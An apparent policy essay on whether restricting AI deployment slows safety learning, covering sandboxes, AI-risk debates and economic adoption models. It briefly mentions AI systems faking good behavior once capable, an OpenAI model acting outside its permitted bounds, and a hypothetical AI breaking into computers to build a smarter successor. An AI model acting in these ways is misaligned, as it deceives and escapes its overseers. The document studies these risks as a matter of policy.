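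Anthropic also restricted Fable 5 by subject. At launch, the filters sent almost all biology questions to the weaker model, because the company feared that someone might use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon. Staff then rewrote the biology filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that the change had cut the number of biology-related requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. The company said that holding back the whole model until the filter was better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Professional work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained blocked. Anthropic could therefore learn from ordinary use of the model in every other field, but the public release would teach it little about how Fable 5 fails when helping virologists. To learn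 about those failures, it planned separate access for vetted researchers.

### Regulatory sandboxes

OpenAI and Anthropic set these limits themselves. A regulatory sandbox gives a limited pilot a legal form. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, pioneered the idea and opened its scheme to applicants in June 2016. More than 50 countries have since adopted sandboxes of some kind.

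The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) explains the procedure. A firm must show that its product is new, could benefit consumers, is ready to test, and needs the sandbox. A case officer helps the firm design the test. Most start-ups then receive a restricted authorization, which limits their business to what their test plan allows. The FCA can also waive some of its rules or state in a letter that it will not take enforcement action. Each firm must have a plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible, and must report its results at the end.

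The FCA adds safeguards to suit the product. Many firms that sent money abroad using digital currencies had to guarantee full refunds if the money was lost. In some tests of automated financial advice, a qualified adviser reviewed the software's recommendations. Firms still learned about risks. In the currency tests, for example, the FCA saw that volatile prices and uncertain transfer times limited how well the services worked. It said the small scale had let firms improve their risk management before a full launch.

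However, the FCA mostly measured firms' progress rather than safety. Its indicators of success for the first year were that 75% of the first group of firms completed their tests and that, of those, about 90% went on toward a wider launch and at least 40% attracted investment. About a third of the firms that tested significantly changed their business model because of what they learned. The indicator closest to safety was that every test complied with the standard safeguards. This shows that firms followed the procedure, but not whether their customers lost less money than they would have otherwise.

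The best-known statistical study of the scheme has the same gap. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compares firms that entered the UK sandbox with similar firms that did not. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. The effect on funding was strongest for small, young firms, which investors know least about. But these results don't measure whether a firm's product is safe. A firm can survive for years while selling bad advice, and investors may value a sandbox firm because it now understands the rules and will get its license sooner.

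A regulator could look for a safety effect by comparing complaints and compensation per customer at firms that went through the sandbox and at similar firms that launched without it. It would have to account for how it chose participants, since firms that were already careful when admitted will still be careful afterwards, even if the testing teaches them nothing. The FCA is selective, accepting 172 of 629 applications up to the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*, and only 13% in 2025, according to its *Innovation Insights*.

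The EU's AI Act provides for AI sandboxes, in which developers build, test and document systems under the supervision of a national authority. Singh and colleagues argue that a regulatory sandbox of any kind can mainly supply knowledge for the regulator, supervised pilots and a record of the process. It cannot by itself show that a system is safe to deploy, they argue, because that depends on the experiment the firm runs inside it. One firm may test thousands of difficult cases, while another may mainly want to know whether customers like the price. At least one firm has used the FCA's sandbox for the more useful kind of test. Count Finance, which makes an app for fully automated financial advice, tested whether its advice was accurate, reliable and compliant. Sandboxes could provide direct evidence on whether supervised use teaches enough if they published error rates from tests like this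 one, and again a year after launch.

### What small trials miss

Suppose an automated adviser gives ruinous advice to one customer in 10,000. In a trial with 500 customers, the chance that anyone receives it is about 5% (1 − 0.9999^500). After a launch to a million customers, about a hundred people will receive it. The firm can improve its odds of catching the fault before launch by testing the software on invented customers, though this has the limits of any laboratory test.

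The people in a trial also differ from later users. OpenAI's first users were its own employees, and the organizations that joined Glasswing in June had to meet security requirements. Hardly anyone in such a group wants to misuse the system, but many of the surprises with GPT-3 came from people who did. Developers can partly make up for this by paying outsiders to attack a system, as Anthropic did. It is harder to recruit a stand-in for someone who is confused or desperate and takes the system's answer at face value. The firms in a sandbox are unusual as well. In 2025, 87% of the firms seeking the FCA's sandbox or its related advice service were start-ups with fewer than ten employees, so their tests provide little evidence about what happens when a large bank gives a similar product to all its customers.

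Supervision also changes what the trial tests. When a qualified adviser reviews every recommendation, customers receive work from both the adviser and the software. If the firm drops the review after launch, customers receive the software's work alone, which the trial hasn't tested unless the firm recorded the adviser's corrections. The people running a trial are also likely to be more alert than those who inherit the system two years later. The firm could run the last part of the trial with only the supervision it will keep after launch. This would increase the risk to customers in the trial, but it would expose fewer people than a launch would. OpenAI's monitor may stay reliable for longer than a human reviewer, since software doesn't get bored. But a person still has to decide whether to resume a paused task, and OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often.

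A limited trial also needs a way to expand into wider use. Anthropic went from about fifty organizations to the general public in nine weeks because it could change its own rules whenever it judged the safeguards ready. A legislature that writes a cap into a statute may take years to raise it, and in the meantime the same small group of users will mostly keep finding the same few faults. A staged permit like California's for driverless vehicles avoids this delay, because a manufacturer that meets the conditions can apply for the next stage without waiting for a new law.

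An outright ban may not allow even a limited trial. Under the Illinois law on AI therapy, a developer might be able to do as OpenAI did and let its own employees try an AI therapist, if that doesn't count as offering therapy to the public, but they would be a poor sample of the people who seek treatment. The law forbids the equivalent of Glasswing, which would be fifty clinics where licensed therapists watched an AI treat willing patients and stepped in when it went wrong. Illinois could add an exception for supervised trials, and some other states already have sandboxes that can cover health AI. Without such an exception, the claim that limited use teaches enough is an argument against the Illinois ban, and the ban's supporters have to show that protecting patients now is worth losing what trials would teach.

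## The case for restricting even if learning slows

A legislator can accept that a ban slows learning and still vote for it. Some defenders of restriction argue that certain failures would leave nobody able to learn from them, or that the people a trial puts at risk never agreed to it. Others argue that slow harms give no warning, or that humans should make some decisions however good the machines become. The argument about unrecoverable failure is the hardest to answer, but it applies to few of the roles that laws now restrict. The argument about consent applies to most of them, but it supports conditions on trials better than it supports bans.

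### Failures that end the learning

Bostrom (2002) argued in *Existential Risks* that trial and error is useless against dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, because it requires someone to be left to learn from the error. People learned to manage epidemics, wars and industrial accidents by living through many of them. With existential risks, he concluded, they need to foresee the danger, act before it occurs, and accept the moral and economic sacrifices of doing so. If restricting AI deployment slows safety learning, that would be one of those sacrifices.

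Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the point to AI in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. Alignment means giving a system goals compatible with human survival, and he argues that developers must get it right on the "first critical try," the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky grants that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but he doubts that enough of it will carry over. Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and others may return after an early patch seemed to fix them. For instance, a system may start faking good behavior only once it is clever enough to see the advantage. Researchers could try to provoke such problems early, in weaker models, but they would have to guess which problems were coming, produce them, and find solutions that still work in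 the stronger system.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that there is only one critical try, but he expects researchers to learn a lot before it from experiments, including experiments on deception. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually rises. But Christiano thinks companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so failures in the market won't force them to solve it in time. Much of the learning he hopes for would come from research, which a law about roles would not restrict.

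John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* argues that trying designs and fixing what goes wrong works in most technical fields, so if AI does kill everyone, it will probably do so through a failure that this process missed. A good record of fixing ordinary faults is therefore weak evidence that developers can fix the worst ones.

Others doubt that there is a critical try at all. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in a later book, compare AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark, where each rung brings a bigger reward and the top one explodes and kills everyone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that experience with AI so far does not suggest a world like that. A commenter on it answered that gradual progress doesn't remove the problem, because developers must still apply lessons from conditions where they can observe their failures to conditions where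 "failure kills the observer." Experience can't easily settle this disagreement, because all of it comes from the first kind of conditions.

For most of the roles that legislators have restricted, though, nobody needs to settle it. A driverless truck can kill a family, and an AI therapist can miss the signs that a client is planning suicide. In Bostrom's terms, such a death is terminal but personal, meaning that the victim dies but other people survive and can find out what went wrong. Some harms fall in between: society survives them but cannot undo what caused them. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back. Economists have modelled how much more slowly people should adopt a technology when they can't reverse the decision.

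Laws about roles are also a poor defense against the danger Yudkowsky describes, which depends on what a system can do. One of his examples is a system smart enough to break into other people's computers and build something smarter than itself there, and a law against AI practicing therapy would not contain it. OpenAI's long-running model acted outside its permitted bounds in 2026 while only the company's own staff were using it. People who fear unrecoverable failure therefore have more reason to care about limits on training and on internal use of the most capable systems than about laws on roles. But Yudkowsky thinks restraint by the leading developers would only delay the danger, because others will catch up unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide.

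### People who never agreed to the trial

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address AI's safety challenges. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi responded in an article for The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, by imagining a drug company that said the same about a drug with known safety problems. Nobody would take the company seriously, he wrote, because drug companies must first test their products on volunteers who have given informed consent. He wants AI companies to test their products the same way, in controlled settings, before releasing them to the public.

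The best reply is that people keep learning about a drug after regulators approve it. Mizrahi himself mentions phase 4 trials, which follow a treatment in a larger population and look for long-term effects. Earlier trials are too small to catch rare side effects, just as small trials of AI miss rare faults. Drug approval is therefore a kind of staged deployment. The comparison is an argument against releasing a product to everyone at once, but also against laws that forbid trials with volunteers, such as the Illinois ban on AI therapy.

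Consent is harder to get for many AI systems than for drugs, because a patient who takes a pill bears most of the risk, while a driverless truck endangers everyone else on the road. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) argues that individual consent is the wrong test in such cases. Nobody can identify all the people a new technology might affect, and if someone could, each of them could veto it, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information they would need to make an informed choice also may not exist yet.

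Van de Poel proposes sixteen conditions for experiments with new technology, drawn partly from codes of ethics for medical research. In place of individual consent, democratically legitimized bodies must approve the experiment. The people in it must know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Because a majority might sacrifice a few people for the common good, he also asks for protection of the vulnerable, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. Other conditions require monitoring, a willingness to stop and a deliberate, gradual increase in scale. He requires a reasonable expectation of some social benefit, but not proof that benefits will outweigh risks, since people rarely know enough about a new technology to compare the two.

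These are conditions for learning through use. Van de Poel takes one of them, that an experiment must not undermine resilience, from Wildavsky. But van de Poel's first condition is that there must be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge. Under that condition, a developer who wanted to expose the public must show that laboratory tests, silent trials and similar methods could not provide it. The developer would then have to prove premise 4, which opponents of restriction usually just assert.

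A pilot of an AI therapist could meet most of the conditions. Clients can read what they are signing up for and leave when they like. Protecting people in crisis would be harder, because they may need help most and be least able to judge the risk. A pilot of self-driving trucks does worse on withdrawal, because other drivers can't realistically stay off the roads, so it has to rely more on public approval and compensation. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* extends the framework to AI at work, where withdrawal is also a problem because an employee who refuses to use the new software may have to find another job.

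Opponents of restriction can also point out that nobody consented to the existing risks, such as sharing the road with exhausted human truckers. This is a fair argument against assuming that leaving the work to humans is morally neutral. Still, a company chooses to run a trial and hopes to profit from it, which is a good reason to make it pay for any injuries the trial causes.

### Harms that give no early warning

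Companies and regulators mostly learn from incidents, such as a crash or a misfiled message, but some harms may never produce one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions cannot run without human work. Governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content than governments that live on taxes from their citizens' labor, and they tend to be less responsive. If AI systems come to do most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues expect other governments to gradually become less responsive too, even if each system does exactly what its users ask.

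People might not notice, because growth could be fast and public services excellent while their influence shrank. By the time they did notice, they might lack the means to reverse it. A clean safety record is poor evidence against a harm of this kind, since the record would look just as clean while the harm was under way. (It can also look clean because someone concealed the failures.)

Something similar could happen within a single office. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how repeated good experiences can make people rely on a system more than its reliability warrants, while severe failures are too rare to correct them. The office may then lose its ability to catch mistakes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions can't rebuild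 lost expertise by normal means because the machines are so much cheaper. Where the threshold lies for any particular profession is an open question.

Van de Poel describes a dilemma, due to David Collingridge, in which people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, it is too entrenched to change easily. Restricting deployment gives people longer to change the technology before it becomes entrenched, although restriction alone doesn't reveal the effects.

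This case is mostly theoretical. Kulveit and colleagues offer a mechanism and historical analogies but no measurements of lost skill or influence from AI, and Kasneci and Kasneci don't estimate how common the failures they describe are. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, so their society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people organize, resist and change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence alone does not mean disempowerment, and that a loss is permanent only if no realistic way back remains. Jedlička's objection is sound but doesn't help opponents of restriction much, because laws like the Illinois ban are examples of the resistance he says Kulveit and colleagues leave out.

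A better reply is that people can look for slow harms directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors and counting how many the human reviewers catch. The clinic with the message sorter could switch it off one morning a month and see how well the nurses cope, which would reveal any decline before anyone got hurt.

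These checks need a system in use, so a complete ban prevents many of them. A cap would work better. If half of a state's clinics used the sorter, researchers could compare their nurses with nurses at the other clinics, whereas general use would leave hardly anyone to compare with. The other clinics would also still have people who knew how to do the job without it.

A temporary ban may not preserve the skill. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to invest less in human abilities as soon as they expect machines to take over the work. A student who thinks AI therapists will be legal in five years may decide not to train as a therapist now. If a state wants to keep the skill, it may have to pay for training as well as restrict the machines.

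### Mandates to keep people in charge

Some people want a human in a role for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse orders, which limits how harshly a government that depends on them can treat the population they come from. AI systems that carried out every order would remove this check. Learning to make those systems more reliable would make the problem worse, so anyone who values the check can accept that deployment produces safety learning and that restriction slows it, and still favor the restriction.

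In other roles it is less clear whether human control is the real aim. One test is whether supporters of a mandate would keep it if the machine made fewer mistakes than the person. If they would, they can answer the learning argument either by denying premise 5, because they mean the role to stay human for good, or by accepting a less reliable machine later in exchange for human control now. If they would drop the mandate once the machine was accurate enough, their concern was reliability, and appealing to human control does not answer the learning argument. The mandate would also hold back some of the evidence they are waiting for.

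People may support a ban on AI therapy because chatbots mishandle suicidal clients, which is a claim about reliability, or because they think a suffering person is owed another human's attention, however reliable chatbots are. Colorado's rule that a clinician must review an insurer's denial of care could likewise be justified because the clinician may catch errors or because patients may deserve a decision from a person who can answer for it. Legislators who rely on both reasons should be willing to say roughly how many additional mistakes they would accept to have a person decide, since patients will be harmed by them.

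Accepting slower learning in exchange for human oversight achieves nothing if the human has no real control. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. They recommend measuring how long reviews take and how often reviewers overrule the system. *Policy myopia* warns that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions can give institutions the legitimacy to delegate even more to AI.

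Kulveit and colleagues favor restrictions but also give the best argument against them. Requiring human oversight sacrifices some of what AI could provide, and companies will try harder to get around the requirement as that sacrifice grows. Countries that adopt such rules may also fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones. But if a mandate is only a stopgap, premise 5 holds after all, because AI will eventually take over the role and people will have had less experience with it when it does. The mandate's supporters then need to show that the gains from delay, such as time to build stronger democratic institutions, were worth that loss of experience.

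### Whether deployment feeds capability more than safety

A more direct challenge to the learning argument is that deployment also helps developers build more capable systems. Sales pay for larger models, and companies learn from customers' reactions how to make products more useful. If systems become more capable faster than developers learn to control them, wide use could leave people less safe even though it teaches developers a lot about safety.

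Some evidence for this comes from inside OpenAI. Nolan reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the company's team on long-term risks from extremely powerful AI, blamed his 2024 departure on a safety culture that had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI never gave it the 20% of computing power the company had promised. These accounts suggest that OpenAI favored products over safety work when allocating resources. They don't show that deployment was to blame, since a company without customers might have had even less to spend on safety. Christiano's point that companies can sell products without solving alignment is a more general reason for concern, because customers' money then rewards capability but not alignment.

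However, some safety research also improves products, as with OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which customers liked. Christiano also expects AI systems to speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, by suggesting ideas and finding flaws in them. He concedes that AI systems will speed up capabilities work too, and that their help doesn't guarantee anyone will solve alignment in time.

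Neither the complaints about OpenAI nor Christiano's forecast compares the two rates. A company could provide better evidence by publishing how much staff time and computing power it devoted to safety and to capability before and after a major release. It could also report whether serious failures per task fell as it gave its models harder work.

Even if deployment improves capabilities more than safety, that is a weak reason to ban AI from a single role. General-purpose models improve through use in many fields, so a ban on AI therapists would barely slow their progress. It would mainly stop developers from learning how the models fail with therapy clients. The imbalance would be a better reason to limit the training or general release of the most capable models.

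## Whether learning needs adoption: the economic models

Whether a government should delay a technology that might be harmful depends on how people would find out about the harm. If time or research will reveal it, waiting gives up some benefits and may prevent a disaster. If only use will reveal it, a government that waits learns nothing and faces the same choice later. Economists have modeled both cases, and much of their disagreement about how fast to adopt AI comes from which case they assume. The numbers below illustrate how the models work and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is.

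### If only use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans formalized the case for early use in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), a draft article for the journal Economic Policy. In his two-period model, a planner who wants the best total outcome for society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each period, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful and discounts second-period results by a factor δ below 1.

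Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9. A planner who could never learn would adopt fully if the benefit, b, exceeded the expected damage, μd, which happens when μ is below 0.25. Otherwise the planner would adopt nothing.

Gans then adds learning by doing. If AI is harmful, a first-period adoption of x₁ produces a signal of harm with probability x₁, so adopting at half scale gives an even chance of discovering the harm and adopting nothing gives no chance. Harmless AI never produces the signal. Silence is therefore good news, and after it the planner lowers the probability of harm from μ to

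μ′ = μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + (1 − μ)]

A planner who starts with a 0.3 probability that AI is harmful, adopts it at half scale and sees no harm lowers that probability to about 0.18. This is below the 0.25 threshold, so a planner who would have refused AI now wants to adopt it everywhere.

Whether this makes early adoption worthwhile depends on whether the planner can undo it. Suppose adoption is reversible. At μ = 0.3, full adoption has an expected first-period result of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. But it also reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. With probability 0.7 it is harmless, and the planner keeps it and gains 1 in the second period. Otherwise the planner withdraws it and gains nothing. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today, and the whole plan is worth 0.43. In general, full adoption pays if b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, which gives the limit

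μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

In the example, the limit is about 0.39, up from 0.25 without learning. (The draft prints d − δb in the denominator, which would make the limit 0.61. This is evidently an error, because under the draft's payoffs a planner at 0.5 who adopted fully would expect to lose 0.55.) The published article, Gans (2025), shares the draft's general conclusion that learning by doing usually favors faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible.

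A cap on adoption does badly in this model. Suppose a law limits first-period use to a tenth of the full scale. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.3 then has only a one-in-ten chance of discovering the harm if it exists. If no harm appears, the probability falls to about 0.28, which is still too high to justify adoption, so the pilot has risked damage without changing the decision. The first period is worth its expected damage only if the cap allows at least about 30% of full adoption. This result comes entirely from the assumption that the chance of a signal rises in proportion to use, which describes many pilots poorly.

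Now suppose that nobody can undo adoption, so second-period use can't fall below first-period use. If silence would persuade the planner to adopt fully in the second period, the expected payoff is

(x₁ + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x₁(1 − x₁)

The first part is what adoption would be worth if the planner learned nothing. The second part is the value of the information, which accounts for most of the effect of irreversibility. The planner discovers a harm with probability x₁ but can act on the discovery only for the share 1 − x₁ that has not yet adopted. The information is therefore worth most at half adoption, because the planner learns nothing if no one adopts and learns too late to act if everyone does.

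The best first-period adoption is ½ + (b − μd) / [2δμ(d − b)], up to a maximum of 1. A planner at μ = 0.2, who would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, should cut first-period adoption to about 0.69. At μ = 0.3 the formula gives 0.38, but the expected payoff is slightly negative, so the planner does better never to adopt at all. The switch comes at about μ = 0.286. The draft puts it at about 0.33 because it leaves out the option of never adopting. Planners between 0.25 and 0.286 expect AI to do more harm than good, but should still adopt it at a little under half scale because of what they could learn.

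Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, where a signal of harm arrives with a fixed probability λ no matter how little people use AI. The table gives his findings on how each kind of learning changes first-period adoption. It also gives the best first-period adoption in the example for an optimist (μ = 0.2) and a pessimist (μ = 0.27) when λ = 0.5. Without either kind of learning, the optimist adopts fully and the pessimist does not adopt at all.

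| How the planner learns | Adoption reversible? | Effect of learning on early adoption | Optimist (0.2) | Pessimist (0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By doing | Yes | Faster | 1 | 1 |
| By doing | No | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| In the lab | Yes | None | 1 | 0 |
| In the lab | No | Slower for optimists, none for pessimists | 0 | 0 |

In the optimist's column, the best initial level of adoption depends heavily on the source of knowledge. If adoption is irreversible and a laboratory has an even chance of finding the harm, the optimist should wait a full period for the laboratory's results. If the same knowledge comes only from use, the optimist should immediately adopt more than two-thirds of the way.

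The model supports a narrower claim than the argument from safety learning. The planner learns from the signal whether AI is harmful, but can respond only by withdrawing it, not by repairing it. Adding repair to the example strengthens the case for early use. If developers could always fix the harm at no cost once they knew about it, the limit under reversible adoption would rise from 0.39 to about 0.48. But the model also assumes that full adoption always exposes a harm. If companies conceal half of the harms, or nobody connects them with the AI, the limit falls to about 0.30, which removes most of the advantage of learning by doing. An opponent of restriction who relies on Gans therefore has good reason to support mandatory incident reporting. The planner also adds up gains and losses across society, so Short's complaint that Wildavsky ignored who bears the harm applies here too.

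### If time reveals the harm

Gans was responding to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, in which the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster comes at a random time, and each sector using the technology then has probability η of being unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen, whether or not anybody is using the technology.

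In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. A disaster does damage worth one to five times an affected sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot stop using the technology afterward. Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

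In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology slows its adoption only when the potential damage is large. They assume that damage grows along with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. Faster improvement also moves more of the total benefit into the distant future, where a few years of delay hardly matter. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

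Irreversibility matters even more here than in Gans's model. A sector should adopt when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is proportional to η. If every sector could switch back immediately, that loss would be zero, and each sector should adopt as soon as the new technology was better than the old one. The recommended decades of delay would therefore disappear without the assumption that adoption is hard to undo, even if the danger of a disaster stayed the same.

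The assumption that people learn about a technology's harms without using it is harder to accept. Acemoglu and Lensman make it for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognize many potential misuses before a technology is widespread. They concede that early adoption might teach society something, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes Gans's argument that people probably can't assess misinformation, disruption to schools or the replacement of workers without real deployment. On this view, a pause makes sense only if people will learn about the harms during it or are extremely worried about them.

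Gans is more careful in his own draft. He thinks laboratory learning works well for things that behave much the same outside the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials, and badly where people change their behavior in response. For example, generative AI might discourage students at first by making their work harder to assess, but help them later by giving them personal tuition. A short test would pick up only the discouragement and might delay a tool that was good for them. A short test might also miss a harm that appears later, as with a social media algorithm that looks innocuous at first.

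Learning by waiting describes a small jurisdiction quite well. Illinois can wait and learn from other states while they allow AI therapy, but not if most of them wait too.

This matters for the policy that Acemoglu and Lensman propose for cases where a government can't set a different tax for each sector. Sectors with low potential damage may use the technology freely, while the others may not use it until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, but it resembles a temporary ban on AI in certain roles more than the supervised trials that usually go by that name. They prove that some policy of this kind always improves on no regulation when companies ignore part of the damage they cause. But the proof relies on people learning more about the technology during the ban. If the failures of AI therapists show up only with therapy clients, and every state bans AI therapists, nobody will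 know more about those failures when the ban ends than when it began.

### How much a small test reveals

Guerreiro and colleagues take an intermediate position. They agree with Gans that information comes from use, but assume that a small test can produce a lot of it. If μ₁ users take part in a test, it produces information with probability

π(μ₁) = (μ₁ / κ)^α

up to a maximum of 1. The symbol μ₁ is a number of users here and has nothing to do with Gans's μ, which is a probability. The number κ is the smallest test that is certain to be informative, so enrolling more people than κ teaches nothing further. The exponent α, which is below 1, describes how quickly information arrives before that point. The smaller it is, the more the first few users reveal.

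Suppose κ is 10,000 and a company runs a pilot with 100 users. The pilot's chance of producing information is less than 2% if α is 0.9, 10% if α is 0.5, and 63% if α is 0.1. People who say limited pilots teach enough are in effect claiming that κ or α is small. Opponents of restriction are claiming that κ is close to the whole population and α is close to 1, which would make the formula almost the same as Gans's proportional rule.

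The best size for a pilot also depends on the value of the information. Guerreiro and colleagues weigh the expected future gain per person from being able to release the system only if it looks safe against the expected net harm each additional tester does to society now. Suppose the gain is 1% of the harm, but a million people would eventually use the system. With α at 0.5 and κ at 10,000, the best pilot has 2,500 users and an even chance of being informative. If κ were 40,000, the best pilot would shrink to 625 users, because each tester would add the same expected harm but reveal less.

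The recommended policy has two stages. If the expected harm is lower than the benefit, the regulator allows release at once. If it is higher, the regulator requires a test and then either permits release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer this to a tax on harm because developers are often more optimistic than regulators, and a tax will hardly deter a developer who thinks a disaster almost impossible. The regulator could adjust the tax if it knew how optimistic the developer was, but developers will pretend to be worried if that lowers their tax. Under the two-stage policy, the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

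The model is somewhat too favorable to pilots. Because α is below 1, the first few testers provide so much information that some test is always worthwhile if the expected harm is too high for immediate release. The first few testers reveal much less about a single rare failure. Doubling the trial of the automated adviser from 500 customers to 1,000 roughly doubles the chance of seeing its one-in-10,000 failure, to about 10%. This is close to Gans's proportional rule, under which a small test may not be worth running. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that short-run harm equals long-run harm on average, so harms that build up slowly and give no early signal would pass the test.

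Irreversible release is a special case of the model in which the future has no weight. Information from a test then has no value, and the only choice is to release the system to everybody or to nobody. In Gans's model, by contrast, a pessimist may still adopt at nearly half scale. Neither result fits a typical pilot, because a small trial is usually easier to undo than general use. For example, a clinic can switch off its message sorter after a month more easily than a health service can after ten years. Both models leave out the possibility that reversibility falls as use grows, which would strengthen the case for starting small.

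### Limits that change with the evidence

The models so far assume that the planner knows how people learn. A regulator seldom does, and the company it regulates usually knows more. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for a rule that works as well as possible even if the regulator is wrong about what the company is learning or wants. In their model, a company scales up a technology that it can't scale back down. Both the company and the regulator learn as the technology grows, but the company learns at least as much and is more willing to take risks.

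The resulting rule is a sandbox with a changing limit. The company may expand freely up to the limit but not beyond it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the project itself, and moves the limit as evidence comes in. Below the limit, the public benefits from the company's private knowledge, because if a company that likes risk decides to stop, a more cautious regulator with the same information would want to stop too. At the limit, the company may want to continue because it has found good evidence of safety or because it cares less about the danger, and the regulator can't tell which.

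Koh and Sanguanmoo also show how learning from deployment can leave people worse off than no learning at all. Suppose a harmful technology causes rare disasters. As long as no disaster occurs, the company grows more confident, and in the worst case its confidence rises just fast enough to justify the next expansion. A regulator with the same information would have stopped long before. A company that expected to learn nothing might have stopped too, but this one continues until a disaster happens. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism" and apply it to Altman's case for gradual release. Their objection shows that a company's growing confidence is a poor reason to let it decide how far to go, but not that gradual release is a mistake.

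A later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), combines learning from use with learning from time. It recommends a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, again revised as evidence arrives. Under the paper's assumptions, this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, and it is the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. The model also allows for a side effect that becomes visible only when use is both widespread and prolonged. A large, short trial and a small, long one might both miss it, even if their results were pooled.

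California's staged permits come fairly close to such a rule, whereas a fixed cap in a statute sets a limit without providing for its revision. A complete ban sets the limit at zero. Nothing can then be learned from use, so only research, time or experience elsewhere can justify raising the limit. Zero may be the right limit for a while if the regulator is pessimistic enough, but a legislature that adopts a ban for this reason should say what evidence would change its mind and who will collect it.

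### Knowledge from research

In the most recent of these models, wider use contributes nothing to safety learning. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system. That danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, so the model concerns the most capable systems and not AI in a particular job.

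In Gan's model, a company learns about safety faster when it gives a larger share of its computing power to safety research. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and Gan gives the study of deployed models as an example. This half is constant, so a company with ten million customers learns no more from them than a company with ten thousand. If a company pauses all research and uses its computing power to serve customers, it learns at half the usual speed. If it moves its computing power from capability research to safety research, it learns at more than twice the usual speed.

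Gan's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to slow AI development. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The company could instead spend a year on safety research alone, then develop its systems on the original schedule and put all its spare computing power into safety. Customers would get nothing for 30 months, but the probability would fall to 8%, even if safety research were only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes.

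Under this plan, the company has no customers during those 30 months, but the model still includes the half of learning that was supposed to come from sources such as deployed AI models. Without that half, learning in the first year would be about 18% slower. The company's staff might supply some of it by using the systems internally, as OpenAI's staff did in 2026, but that would still be learning from use, on a smaller scale.

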